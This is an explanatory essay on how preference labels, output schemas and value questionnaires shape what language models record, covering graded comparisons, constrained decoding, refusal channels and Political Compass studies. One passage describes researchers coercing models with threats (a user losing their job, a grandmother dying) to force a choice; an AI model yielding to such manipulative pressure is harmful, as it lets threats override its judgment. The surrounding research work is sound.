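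The payments were also hypothetical. People often say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Rescaling would remove the error if labelers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, but not if they exaggerated more for causes that sound admirable, such as medical safety. The reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets are another reason for caution about prices.

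Some judgments can't be expressed as an amount. If an annotator thinks a nurse must never lie to a patient, any amount they name would imply that enough small improvements elsewhere could outweigh that rule.

### When recording only the winner works better

*When Less Is More*, the 2025 study that simulated rankings from graded comparisons, gives the best argument against collecting preference strength. It also proves that, with enough comparisons, reducing graded answers to wins and losses makes ranking mistakes less likely.

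Suppose A is better than B, and 60% of annotators choose A. Half of the annotators on each side say "slightly better", which counts as 1 point, and half say "much better", which counts as 3. After 100 comparisons, B is ahead about 3.5% of the time if we add up the points, but only about 2% of the time if we count wins. The points add noise because a few enthusiastic supporters of B can outweigh more numerous but mild supporters of A.

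This happens because the proof assumes that strong answers are equally common among people who choose the better option and people who choose the worse one. It also assumes that the share of "much better" answers in each group stays the same however large the true gap is. Strength then contains no information about which option is better, and a statistical method that accounted for this would ignore it. The proof also covers a simple counting method and excludes ties.

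Real annotators don't seem to fit this assumption well. In Meta's Llama 2 data, a model could predict strong preferences about safety far more accurately than negligible ones, so the strength of a preference indicated how reliable the choice was.

The researchers also tested their idea on real film ratings. For pairs of popular films, they used the ratings of 70% of the people who had rated both to decide which film was better, then checked the answer against the other 30%. Counting wins predicted the remaining people's preferences significantly better than adding up differences in ratings. But the test was to predict which film each person preferred, and the majority's choice is a natural way to do that. Adding up rating differences comes closer to comparing how much people like each film on average. If 55 people slightly prefer one film and 45 strongly prefer the other, the two methods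 should disagree.

The video project provides more support for comparisons. Its annotators also scored each video from 1 to 5, and reward models trained on their comparisons were consistently more accurate than models trained on their scores. The researchers attribute this to annotators still being able to see a difference between two videos with the same score.

These results are good reasons to prefer wins and losses when a developer wants a single ranking from noisy answers, but annotators may still have had more to say. In the medical example, the order of the replies on each prompt was clear, and the developer needed to know which improvement mattered more. A developer can also convert graded answers to binary ones later, but can't recover preference strengths that nobody recorded.

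### Separate criteria

Separate labels can record a conflict between criteria, such as honesty and comfort in the nurse's case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls reducing all criteria to one number "scalar collapse" and suggests a reward model with separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The criteria usually share most of the model's network, and each has its own output.

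Asking a model to score each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that the scores will be independent. In the video project, an early design gave the same video different visual-quality scores when the researchers paired it with different prompts. They reordered the input so that the model scored visual quality and motion before it read the prompt. This raised accuracy on motion by one or two percentage points but slightly lowered it on visual quality.

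Training still usually requires a single number, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted average. Suppose the honest reply scores 9 for honesty and 3 for comfort, while the lie scores 2 and 8. With equal weights, the honest reply averages 6 and the lie 5. If the weight on honesty falls below about 42%, the lie scores higher. The annotators' labels are the same in both cases, so the developer who sets the weights decides which reply training favors.

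The video researchers measured the effect of such weights by steering an existing video generator with different combinations of them. The table shows how often the project's own reward model scored the steered videos higher than the original generator's on each criterion.

| Weights (visual, motion, prompt) | Visual quality | Motion | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
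| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

When prompt matching had no weight, the videos looked much better but usually matched the request less well. With separate labels, developers can try all these combinations without asking annotators anything new, and could let users choose their own. However, annotators must make three judgments for each pair instead of one.

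A weighted average also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a failure on another. This suits visual quality and motion, but not the views of a nurse who thinks honesty should give way only when the truth would do immediate harm. *Safe RLHF* used its separate safety labels to train a second model that scores harm. A developer can then set a limit on harm that applies however helpful a response is, but a fixed limit would still not record the nurse's exception.

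Rubrics can be more specific. A rubric is a checklist for a particular prompt, with points for each item. For the frightened patient, it might give 5 points for saying nothing false, 3 for asking what the patient wants to know, and 2 for a kind tone. A kind question would score 10, a kind and honest explanation 7, and the comforting lie 2. Lambert counts rubrics as a form of AI feedback, since a language model can check the items. An ordinary program can check some items, such as the requirement in Lambert's example that every sentence in a poem start with "g".

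Like a closed survey question, a rubric records only what its writers chose to include. Without the item about asking, the question and the explanation would both score 7, and the scores would not train the model to ask. The points also set how much each item counts, so developers still have to choose their priorities, though a rubric makes those priorities easier to inspect.

### Written reasons

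Annotators who can write freely aren't limited to criteria someone else listed. An annotator who chose the honest reply might add that the AI should first have asked what the patient wanted to know. That comment describes a third reply, which a tie or a payment couldn't do. Written reasons can also expose bad grounds for a choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a comment such as "B sounds more certain" would reveal this.

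A reward model can't turn a comment into a score directly, so developers need an intermediate step, such as revising the reply. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, the 2025 project that told annotators to avoid ties, annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and explained why. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version was paired with the one before it for training, with the new version as the preferred reply. The training data was still binary, but annotators had helped create the replies being compared.

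An LLM judge can also write its reasons before it gives a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that asks the judge to compare two replies, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with A or B for the better reply, or C for a tie. If training uses only the final letter, writing the explanation can improve the verdict, but the trained model doesn't learn from any exceptions in the explanation. Lambert adds that such judges tend to do worse than conventional reward models on tests of reward modeling.

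Written feedback takes longer to collect, and somebody has to interpret it. Annotators may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds, and a model that revises a reply may misinterpret what they meant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists critiques as a possible kind of preference data, but explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit the usual statistical models. Even projects that collect reasons may compute preferences without them, as Wang and colleagues did.

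Collecting reasons for a small share of comparisons may be the most practical compromise. If several annotators independently write that the chatbot should have asked a question first, the developer learns that both replies had the same flaw and can add a better reply before collecting thousands more comparisons.

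## Schemas that restrict what a model can write

An annotator who dislikes every option on a form can skip the question, but a language model often can't, because a program has to read its answer in a format the developer has already fixed. The developer sets this format with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values an output may contain. For the question about the frightened patient, the schema might contain a single field that permits only "yes" and "no".

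Developers can ask for such a format in the prompt, but models don't reliably comply. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, produced valid output 55.7% of the time when the prompt asked for a format and 92.2% of the time when software enforced it. The software uses constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the schema.

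### How the software enforces a schema

Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe the standard procedure.

1. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a checker, which works like a map of every point the output can reach and what may follow it.
2. At each step, the checker finds the tokens that could still lead to a complete, valid output.
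3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It samples one of the permitted tokens, adds it to the text and returns to step 2, until the checker permits the model to stop.

Compiling a complex schema can take one to five seconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but the software only has to compile each schema once. The repeated checks also take time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of 5% to 27% on current software.

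Finding the permitted tokens is hard because tokens don't line up with the units of a schema. One token may contain the whole value "true", another only "tru", and a third two closing brackets. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each one from scratch would take seconds per step, so developers have taken shortcuts. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier research in which some of the faster algorithms produced invalid output and others blocked tokens they should have permitted. Bhat and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that one algorithm permits exactly the right tokens, under stated assumptions about the schema. While writing the proof, they found a bug in the algorithm's published version that could let a model stop in the middle of a value.

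Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee a finished answer. Dang, Song and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) that a model can keep opening brackets, each of them permitted, until it reaches its length limit. More importantly for value judgments, the checker only determines which outputs are valid and has no information about what the model would have written without it.

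### When the likeliest answer is missing

Suppose that when a model can write freely, it answers the question about the nurse with "it depends" or a refusal 60% of the time, "no" 25% of the time and "yes" 15% of the time. A yes/no field rules out the answers that made up the 60%, and rescaling the remaining 40% to 100% raises "no" to 62.5% (25/40) and "yes" to 37.5% (15/40).

The output contains no trace of the 60%. The table compares this model with two others that would produce the same record.

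| "It depends" or refusal | "No" | "Yes" | Share permitted | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 62.5% |

The model in the last row almost never gives a verdict, but a developer who asked the question a thousand times would get about 625 "no" answers from each of the three models.

The fourth column is the feasible mass, the probability a model gives, before any constraint, to the outputs that the schema allows. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, define it for each step as the total probability of the permitted next tokens, α. They show that masking and rescaling change the model's probabilities by

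distortion = ln(1/α),

using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The distortion is 0 in the second row, 0.92 in the first and 4.8 in the last. It adds up over the whole output, so many small distortions can amount to a large one.

A low feasible mass sometimes reflects only a difference in form. A model that would naturally begin with "The answer is", for example, gives very little probability to an opening bracket, even though the schema may not have suppressed any judgment. To find out whether it has, a developer has to look at which tokens the software blocked. If they are the beginnings of "It depends" or "I can't", the schema has removed a position the model would have taken. Recording the blocked tokens is easy if the developer has access to the model's probabilities.

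### When permitted answers come out in the wrong proportions

Masking can also distort the balance between answers that the schema allows. Suppose the permitted values are now "permissible" and "wrong". The model starts with "permissible" 60% of the time, but nine times in ten it would go on to add a condition. It starts with "wrong" the other 40% of the time, and would add a condition only one time in ten.

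| Verdict | Opens with it | Then stops | Unqualified answer | Share after masking | Share of the model's own unqualified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 60% | 10% | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| Wrong | 40% | 90% | 36% | 40% | 86% |

Both opening words are valid, so the software blocks neither, and the model picks "permissible" 60% of the time. The software then blocks the condition that would normally have followed, but the model can no longer go back and choose the other word. If the software always takes the most likely token instead of sampling, it will return "permissible" every time.

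Masking divides the probability of each valid answer by what Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass at every step, which is the probability the model gives to the allowed options. The feasible mass is 1 at the first word in both cases. At the next step it is 0.1 after "permissible" and 0.9 after "wrong", so the answers' probabilities become 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 and 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. Masking raises an answer's probability by the largest factor when it rules out the most probability at the steps leading to that answer. A developer who measured the feasible mass only at the first word would miss this effect.

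Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, illustrate the same problem with a shopping assistant that must recommend an item from a fixed list. Without the restriction, the model would tend to write "soccer shoes", which the shop doesn't stock. With it, once the model has written "soccer", it can only finish with "soccer gloves". It therefore recommends gloves 60% of the time, although it gave them a probability of only 6% and gave "used soccer shoes", which are in stock, 32.4%.

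For the shop, the proportions among the model's own valid answers are clearly the better target. The choice is less clear for the moral question, because 54% of the model's free answers were "permissible" with a condition attached. The 60% is more useful for finding out which way the model leans, and the 14% for finding out which verdict it gives without reservations. A single field can report only one of these figures, and a later reader may not know which one it is.

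### Methods that reduce the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard every output that breaks the schema. In the example, 42 of 100 free answers would fit the schema, and 6 of those would be "permissible", which is the correct 14%. Dang and colleagues note that this is impractical for most real schemas, because almost no free output would satisfy them.

Ye and colleagues keep the masking but accept each finished output only with a probability equal to the product of its feasible masses. The masked model produces "permissible" 60% of the time and "wrong" 40% of the time. The method keeps a tenth of the "permissible" outputs and nine tenths of the "wrong" ones, which again leaves 6% and 36%. It would need about 2.4 attempts per answer in this example, and could need a hundred if the feasible mass were 1%. If the method rejects too many outputs in a row,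 it generates a new batch and chooses one, giving more weight to those with a higher acceptance probability, so it always returns something valid.

Another approach develops many partial outputs in parallel, regularly dropping those that have run into low-probability continuations and copying the more promising ones. Dang and colleagues made this more efficient by adding a small statistical model that estimates which openings are likely to have a good valid ending. In the example, before the language model writes "permissible", such an estimate could show that an answer rarely ends after that word.

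These methods all aim to match the proportions the model would have produced among valid answers, and none can recover an answer that the schema forbids. For the yes/no field with a feasible mass of 40%, a perfect correction would still return "no" 62.5% of the time.

Drafting instead changes what the model has read before it fills in the schema. Reddy and colleagues have the model answer freely, then show it that draft while it writes the structured version under masking. One of their examples asks for *x* in 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. With masking alone, the model wrote 27, which is only the result of the first step, but with a draft it wrote the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting raised the average share of outputs that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. For a very small model on school mathematics, the share rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

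A maths draft ends in a number, which fits the schema, but a draft about the nurse might well end with "it depends on what the patient asked for", and the second step would still have to turn this into "yes" or "no". The draft is then the only record of the conditions on that verdict, so a developer can see them only if the draft is saved.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats made models worse at tasks that need reasoning, and researchers have argued about this since. It also found that strict formats could help with classification, where a fixed list of answers keeps models from giving answers outside it. Most models did about as well as with no format when they answered freely and then converted the answer. Reddy and colleagues blame the losses on masking.

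Comparisons between free text and enforced JSON usually change both the prompt, which now asks for JSON, and the decoding, which enforces it. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by testing six open-weight models on the same prompt with and without the masking that enforces the format. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the prompt alone was enough to produce it.

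One explanation is that a request for structure cuts the reasoning short. Structured answers were typically 162 tokens shorter than free ones, and models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the length changed the most. Answering first and formatting afterwards significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Three recent commercial models did little or no worse when asked for structured answers. The results in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) fit this explanation. On hard maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60% in free text, 51% when OpenAI's software only required valid JSON (a difference that could be due to chance) and 34% when the prompt contained a long schema.

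*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) reported ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, on eleven open models. With the same prompt and expected format, masking generally matched or improved accuracy. The choice of format affected accuracy far more than masking did. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, with masking in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.3% when it reasoned freely and a second model put the answer into JSON.

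Part of the benefit the researchers found from masking comes from making answers readable to the scoring program. Without masking, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON, because only 0.2% of its outputs followed the format exactly. With masking, it scored 86.7%. The researchers counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in the marks that set off computer code. They justify this by noting that the prompt hadn't asked for those marks, but the measured benefit would have been smaller if the program had accepted them.

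Verma's results from November 2026 are in the opposite direction. The table compares them with the averages from *The Format Tax*, in percentage-point changes.

| Models tested | Asking for the format | Then enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six models | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Verma, Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 | −25.3 |

On the same set of maths problems, masking lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 80.5% to 55.2% in Verma's test, but raised the score of a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, from 42.1% to 71.8% in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Nguyen and colleagues' strict scoring probably explains some of the difference, because it lowers the score without masking. The two tests also used different software. Most of the evidence suggests that the prompt and the format are the larger cause of lower scores, but a developer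 can't assume that masking is harmless for a particular model.

### What the no-harm proof leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't hurt if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. If *P* is the probability that the model writes the correct answer freely, masking raises it to

*P* / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T),

where each α is the feasible mass at one step on the way to that answer. Since no α is larger than 1, the result can't be smaller than *P*.

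This doesn't contradict the example in which masking returned "permissible" too often. If "wrong" is the correct answer there, masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, as the proof implies, but it also raises the probability of "permissible" from 6% to 60%. Masking does slightly better than free writing in the proof because every qualified answer counts as a failure. If we count only unqualified answers, masking does much worse, since it lowers the share that are "wrong" from 86% to 40%.

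The proof also assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the proof fails otherwise. Their experiments show how useful a true assumption about the answer can be. When the software required exactly four letters in the task with four names, Llama 3 8B improved from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing only the JSON format made no difference. A yes/no field also assumes that the answer is "yes" or "no". For a moral question this may be false, because the best answer may be "it depends".

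In one of their smaller experiments, models had to classify film reviews, and the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative". When the software blocked those words and permitted only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing", the accuracy of four models fell by 6 to 9 points, even though they could still express the right verdict. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar effect in programming. The software blocked a call to a function that the model would have defined later, so the model called an existing function instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that well-designed schemas rarely exclude the correct answer, which is plausible for product codes and dates but less so for a field that reduces an ethical question to two values.

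### Tests on declining and on judgments

Almost all of this research measures accuracy on questions with one right answer. *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to constraints that decide an answer's content. Very few studies directly test how enforcing a schema affects refusals, hedging or moral judgments. A few experiments come close, but none compares a model's hedged moral answers with its answers under an enforced schema.

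The closest study, *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026, a different Lee), tested whether small models still decline when they should. Each model saw a request and ten software tools, and had to name the right tool or answer "None" if none was suitable. The software restricted the output to those eleven answers, so the model could always decline. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with free writing.

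| Qwen3 model | Declining, English | Declining, Korean | Choosing a tool, English | Choosing a tool, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 | +17.0 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 | +11.2 | +10.1 |
| 4B | −8.8 | +1.5 | +59.6 | +62.7 |

The constraint always made the models better at choosing a tool, but in four of six cases it made them clearly worse at declining. A schema that contains the option to decline can therefore still make a model decline less often.

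Lee also measured the effect of the mask separately from that of the short-answer limit that comes with it. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered accuracy on declining to choose a tool by 20.0 points, and adding the mask then raised it by 19.5, so the near-zero result in the table combines two large, opposite effects. The mask restored accuracy mostly by repairing the form of the answers. Of the 698 wrong responses it turned into correct refusals to choose a tool, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

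The share of probability that the mask removed predicted the damage only above about 48%, where the damage grew steeply. Lee found this threshold in an analysis that wasn't planned in advance, so it needs confirmation. The tests also covered only one family of small models, and they measured errors such as wrongly picking a weather tool rather than moral judgments.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested judgments by having eight models approve or deny requests and measuring how far an emotional story swayed their decisions. Across 5,760 trials, the story's effect differed by only 0.2 percentage points between answers given in a JSON schema and answers explained in free text. This is decent evidence that a schema doesn't change how easily emotion sways such decisions. However, the free-text prompt also told the models to state a decision, so the experiment couldn't show how often they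 would have declined to decide without that instruction.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to name one thing from each of 31 broad categories, so every question had many good answers. Asking for JSON reduced the variety of the answers by 0.22 bits, roughly equivalent to having 14% fewer equally likely answers. Enforcing the schema reduced it by only another 0.03 bits. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the request mostly made popular answers more popular. If the same happens with moral questions, asking for JSON could make a model's views look more uniform, but nobody seems to have tested this.

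### Where a refusal goes

If the software enforced a schema without exception, a model would have to fill in the fields and could never refuse an unsafe request. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises that outputs will always follow the developer's schema, with no required field missing and no value from outside a fixed list, but also that programs can detect refusals made for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that when the model declines, its message appears in a separate text value called "refusal" in place of the structured output. A developer's program should check for a refusal or an incomplete answer before it reads the fields.

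This improves on a bare yes/no field, but it covers only one kind of declining. Suppose the 60% in the nurse example consists of 10% refusals and 50% "it depends". The refusals may come back through the separate channel, but the model still has no way to return "it depends", which is an ordinary answer that raises no safety concern. A user on OpenAI's forum described a practical version of this problem in *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, asking OpenAI to add a way for the model to decline when an image contained nothing to extract.

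The separate channel may not catch every refusal either. In another forum thread, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, users reported that a model wrote "I'm sorry" in an ordinary text field and left the refusal value empty. When the schema had only a whole-number field for a word count, the output was 0. These reports come from a few users of one version of the software, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do show how a zero or an empty string can hide a refusal, since a program would read the 0 as a real word count.

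### Optional, "other" and free-text fields

Developers can allow more answers by changing the schema. The table shows how three common changes would affect the considered answer about the nurse, which includes an exception for immediate harm and a question about what the patient had asked for.

| Change to the yes/no field | What the model can now record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model may leave it empty | That it gives no verdict | Whether it declined, had no view or lacked facts |
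| "Other" is a permitted value | That neither "yes" nor "no" fits | What would have fitted |
| A text field for conditions stands beside it | The exception and the question | How a program should act on them |

An empty field or "other" can stand for any of several judgments, as can a single "neither" button on a comparison screen. Named values such as "depends on the circumstances", "not enough information" and "declines to judge" would distinguish them. The survey experiments also suggest that naming an answer matters, since people rarely gave an answer that wasn't listed.

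When a schema offers a poorly chosen list of values, a model can put nearly every case under one of them. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had a small model explain its own mistakes by choosing one of five error types. In the first round, it chose "formatting mismatch" for 96 of 100 mistakes. The model's overall accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when it could describe its mistakes freely, although a difference of that size could be chance. The automatic marking was strict about form, so some of those 96 diagnoses may have been partly right. Still, a developer who sees one value in 96% of records should consider whether the list caused it before drawing conclusions about the model.

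Adding a way out can also distort the answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added the option "Unknown" to questions that models could otherwise answer, and the models chose it often. They also did so when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a synonym or even a random word, which suggests that models choose an additional option partly because it is there. If a developer adds "depends on the circumstances", the share of answers it receives is therefore not a direct measure of how often the model has reservations. Giving the option a meaningless name in a test run would show how much of that share comes from having an extra option.

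With a free-text field, developers don't have to guess every possible answer in advance. The schema must include that field, because developers often forbid any field they haven't listed, as OpenAI's own example does. Asking for the verdict before the explanation can also change the verdict. A program that acts only on "yes" or "no" will ignore a condition stated in the next field. A value such as "depends" is more useful in such cases, because the developer can have the program stop and pass the case to a person, who can read the text.

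To find out which answers the schema still leaves out after these changes, a developer can run a sample of the same questions without the schema or the request for JSON and read the model's answers. If many of the answers about the nurse begin by asking what the patient wants to know, the schema needs a field for questions.

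## Testing a model's values with fixed answers

Most tests of a trained model's values use questionnaires written for people, or moral dilemmas with listed answers. Like an output schema, a questionnaire can leave out the answer a model would have given. If the options or instructions shaped the result, a published claim that a model is left-wing or puts honesty first may not hold outside the test.

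### From a question to a recorded answer

A typical prompt contains an instruction, a statement and some lettered options. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compare three common ways of turning a model's response into an answer:

- Read the probabilities the model gives to the option letters as its next token, and rescale them.
- Calculate how probable the model finds each complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", and rescale those figures.
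- Let the model write, usually several times, and search the text for one of the options.

The first method is the fastest because the model doesn't have to write anything, but it ignores every other way the reply could have begun, much as token masking does. The third method can miss less likely answers. With five samples at a common temperature setting, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing.

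Researchers who let the model write its own replies also need a rule for those that choose no option. Suppose a model responds ten times to the statement "A nurse may lie to a frightened patient", agreeing three times, disagreeing twice and explaining five times that it depends. These replies can produce three different results, depending on the rule.

| Rule for the five replies that choose no option | Agree | Disagree | No option chosen |
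|---|---|---|---|
| Report them separately | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 40% | – |
| Split them evenly between the options | 55% | 45% | – |

Shen and colleagues use the last rule because, they argue, such a reply gives no information about which option the model favours. The rule doesn't change the leading answer, but it makes a model that usually answers "it depends" look undecided between agreeing and disagreeing.

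None of the three methods gave stable results on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, when the prompt's style, the order of the options and the option labels varied. The measured values also correlated only weakly with how the models rated actions in matching situations, such as taking elderly parents into the family home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) recommends letting models reason before they answer and collecting dozens of samples.

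### The Political Compass Test

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) drew wide attention to these problems by examining the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places each respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

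The researchers first showed ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never picked an option, and even the model that picked one most often did so only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that picked none, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six refused to answer.

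The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't comply. GPT-3.5 picked an option at least 80.6% of the time, but GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats. The way a researcher applies pressure therefore affects which models receive a score at all.

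Small changes in wording also changed the result. Across ten versions of the opening question, GPT-3.5's position ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on axes that run from −10 to 10. Those two points are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own 2020 chart, although all ten positions were in the left-libertarian quarter.

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to take a clear stance on each proposition in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly on a sample of 200. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

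This one-way pattern suggests that much of the change had little to do with politics. The models may tend to agree with statements on a questionnaire, or to argue against them in an essay. Either habit would change a model's position on the compass, because the test scores agreement with some propositions as left-wing and with others as right-wing. Reversing every proposition in the test would help separate such habits from political opinions. Evasive free-text answers can't explain the result, since the researchers demanded a clear stance in both formats.

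Those models are now old, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found similar problems with eight models from the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model the test in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. Most of the models leaned left-libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected their positions. So did asking a model to discuss the proposition before it chose an answer.

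The Political Compass website doesn't publish its scoring rule, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They then divided the variation in a model's score into two parts:

total variance = average variance within one prompt + variance of the average score between prompts.

Repeating one prompt reveals only the first part, as with the models that labelled tweets. The reconstruction also showed that a single run can be unreliable: if a model picked every answer at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points and its social score about 1.2. Over many runs, both scores would average out at the centre, so a small model that answers at random, regardless of the questions, can look like a political moderate.

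Debevc and colleagues recommend averaging over many designs. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary prompt, but the average may not match how the model answers in any one language or format that people use.

### Option order and language

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested 5,760 versions of each of 24 questions from the European Values Study, more than most researchers could afford. Each question had five possible answers, which for most questions ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers used the survey's existing translations into eight languages and presented the answers in all 120 possible orders, with letters or numbers as labels and three different endings to the prompt.

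The researchers first gave ten of the questions to more than thirty open-weight models. Only seven models gave their own most common answer more than 40% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from random picking. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59.3% over all 24 questions. Its figure rises to 77.4% if "agree" and "strongly agree" are counted as one answer, and "disagree" and "strongly disagree" as another.

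These averages combine questions with very different results. The researchers measured the spread of answers on a scale from 0, where the model always took the same side, to 1.58, where it agreed, disagreed and stayed neutral equally often. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11 on a question about taxes for the environment, so its answer hardly depended on the prompt. It scored 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure, which means that answer depended almost entirely on the prompt. Asking each question only once would not have revealed this difference.

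Order also matters when there are only two options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between two responses to the same situation, showing each pair in both orders. The order had a significant effect in all 18 model set-ups with enough usable data. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, and the strongest lean was about 16 percentage points from an even split. Researchers can limit this problem with little extra effort by asking in both orders and counting only the choices that stay the same.

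Correcting for language is harder, because a translation can change the question. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed which model scored higher in four or five of the ten pairs of models on each axis. Some of these reversals were between models with very similar scores, so they may not mean much. New translations produced the same broad pattern, but particular shifts changed in size and sometimes direction.

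By contrast, a 2026 study by Weeber and others found very few significant differences between languages, according to Levy Yeyati and colleagues. It used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages and covered only the six models, out of 15, that passed robustness tests. This screening makes sense because an unstable answer can't show a clear effect of language, but it may also have removed the models most sensitive to any change. The questionnaires differed too, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Labat and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on the question, since the more consistent models answered some questions nearly the same way in every language but gave stable, language-specific answers to others.

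### Everyday dilemmas under four sets of instructions

Most people who bring a moral problem to a chatbot describe what happened and ask for advice. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum has five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

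GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post. To test how easily the verdicts changed, the researchers had another model rewrite the posts without changing the main conflict.

- Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. The models changed their verdicts about as often when they simply judged the same post again.
- Added cues about who was right, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%.
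- Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed 24.3%.

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. This was fairly typical, since 54.0% of verdicts blaming no one changed after a rewrite, compared with 8.9% of verdicts blaming the other person.

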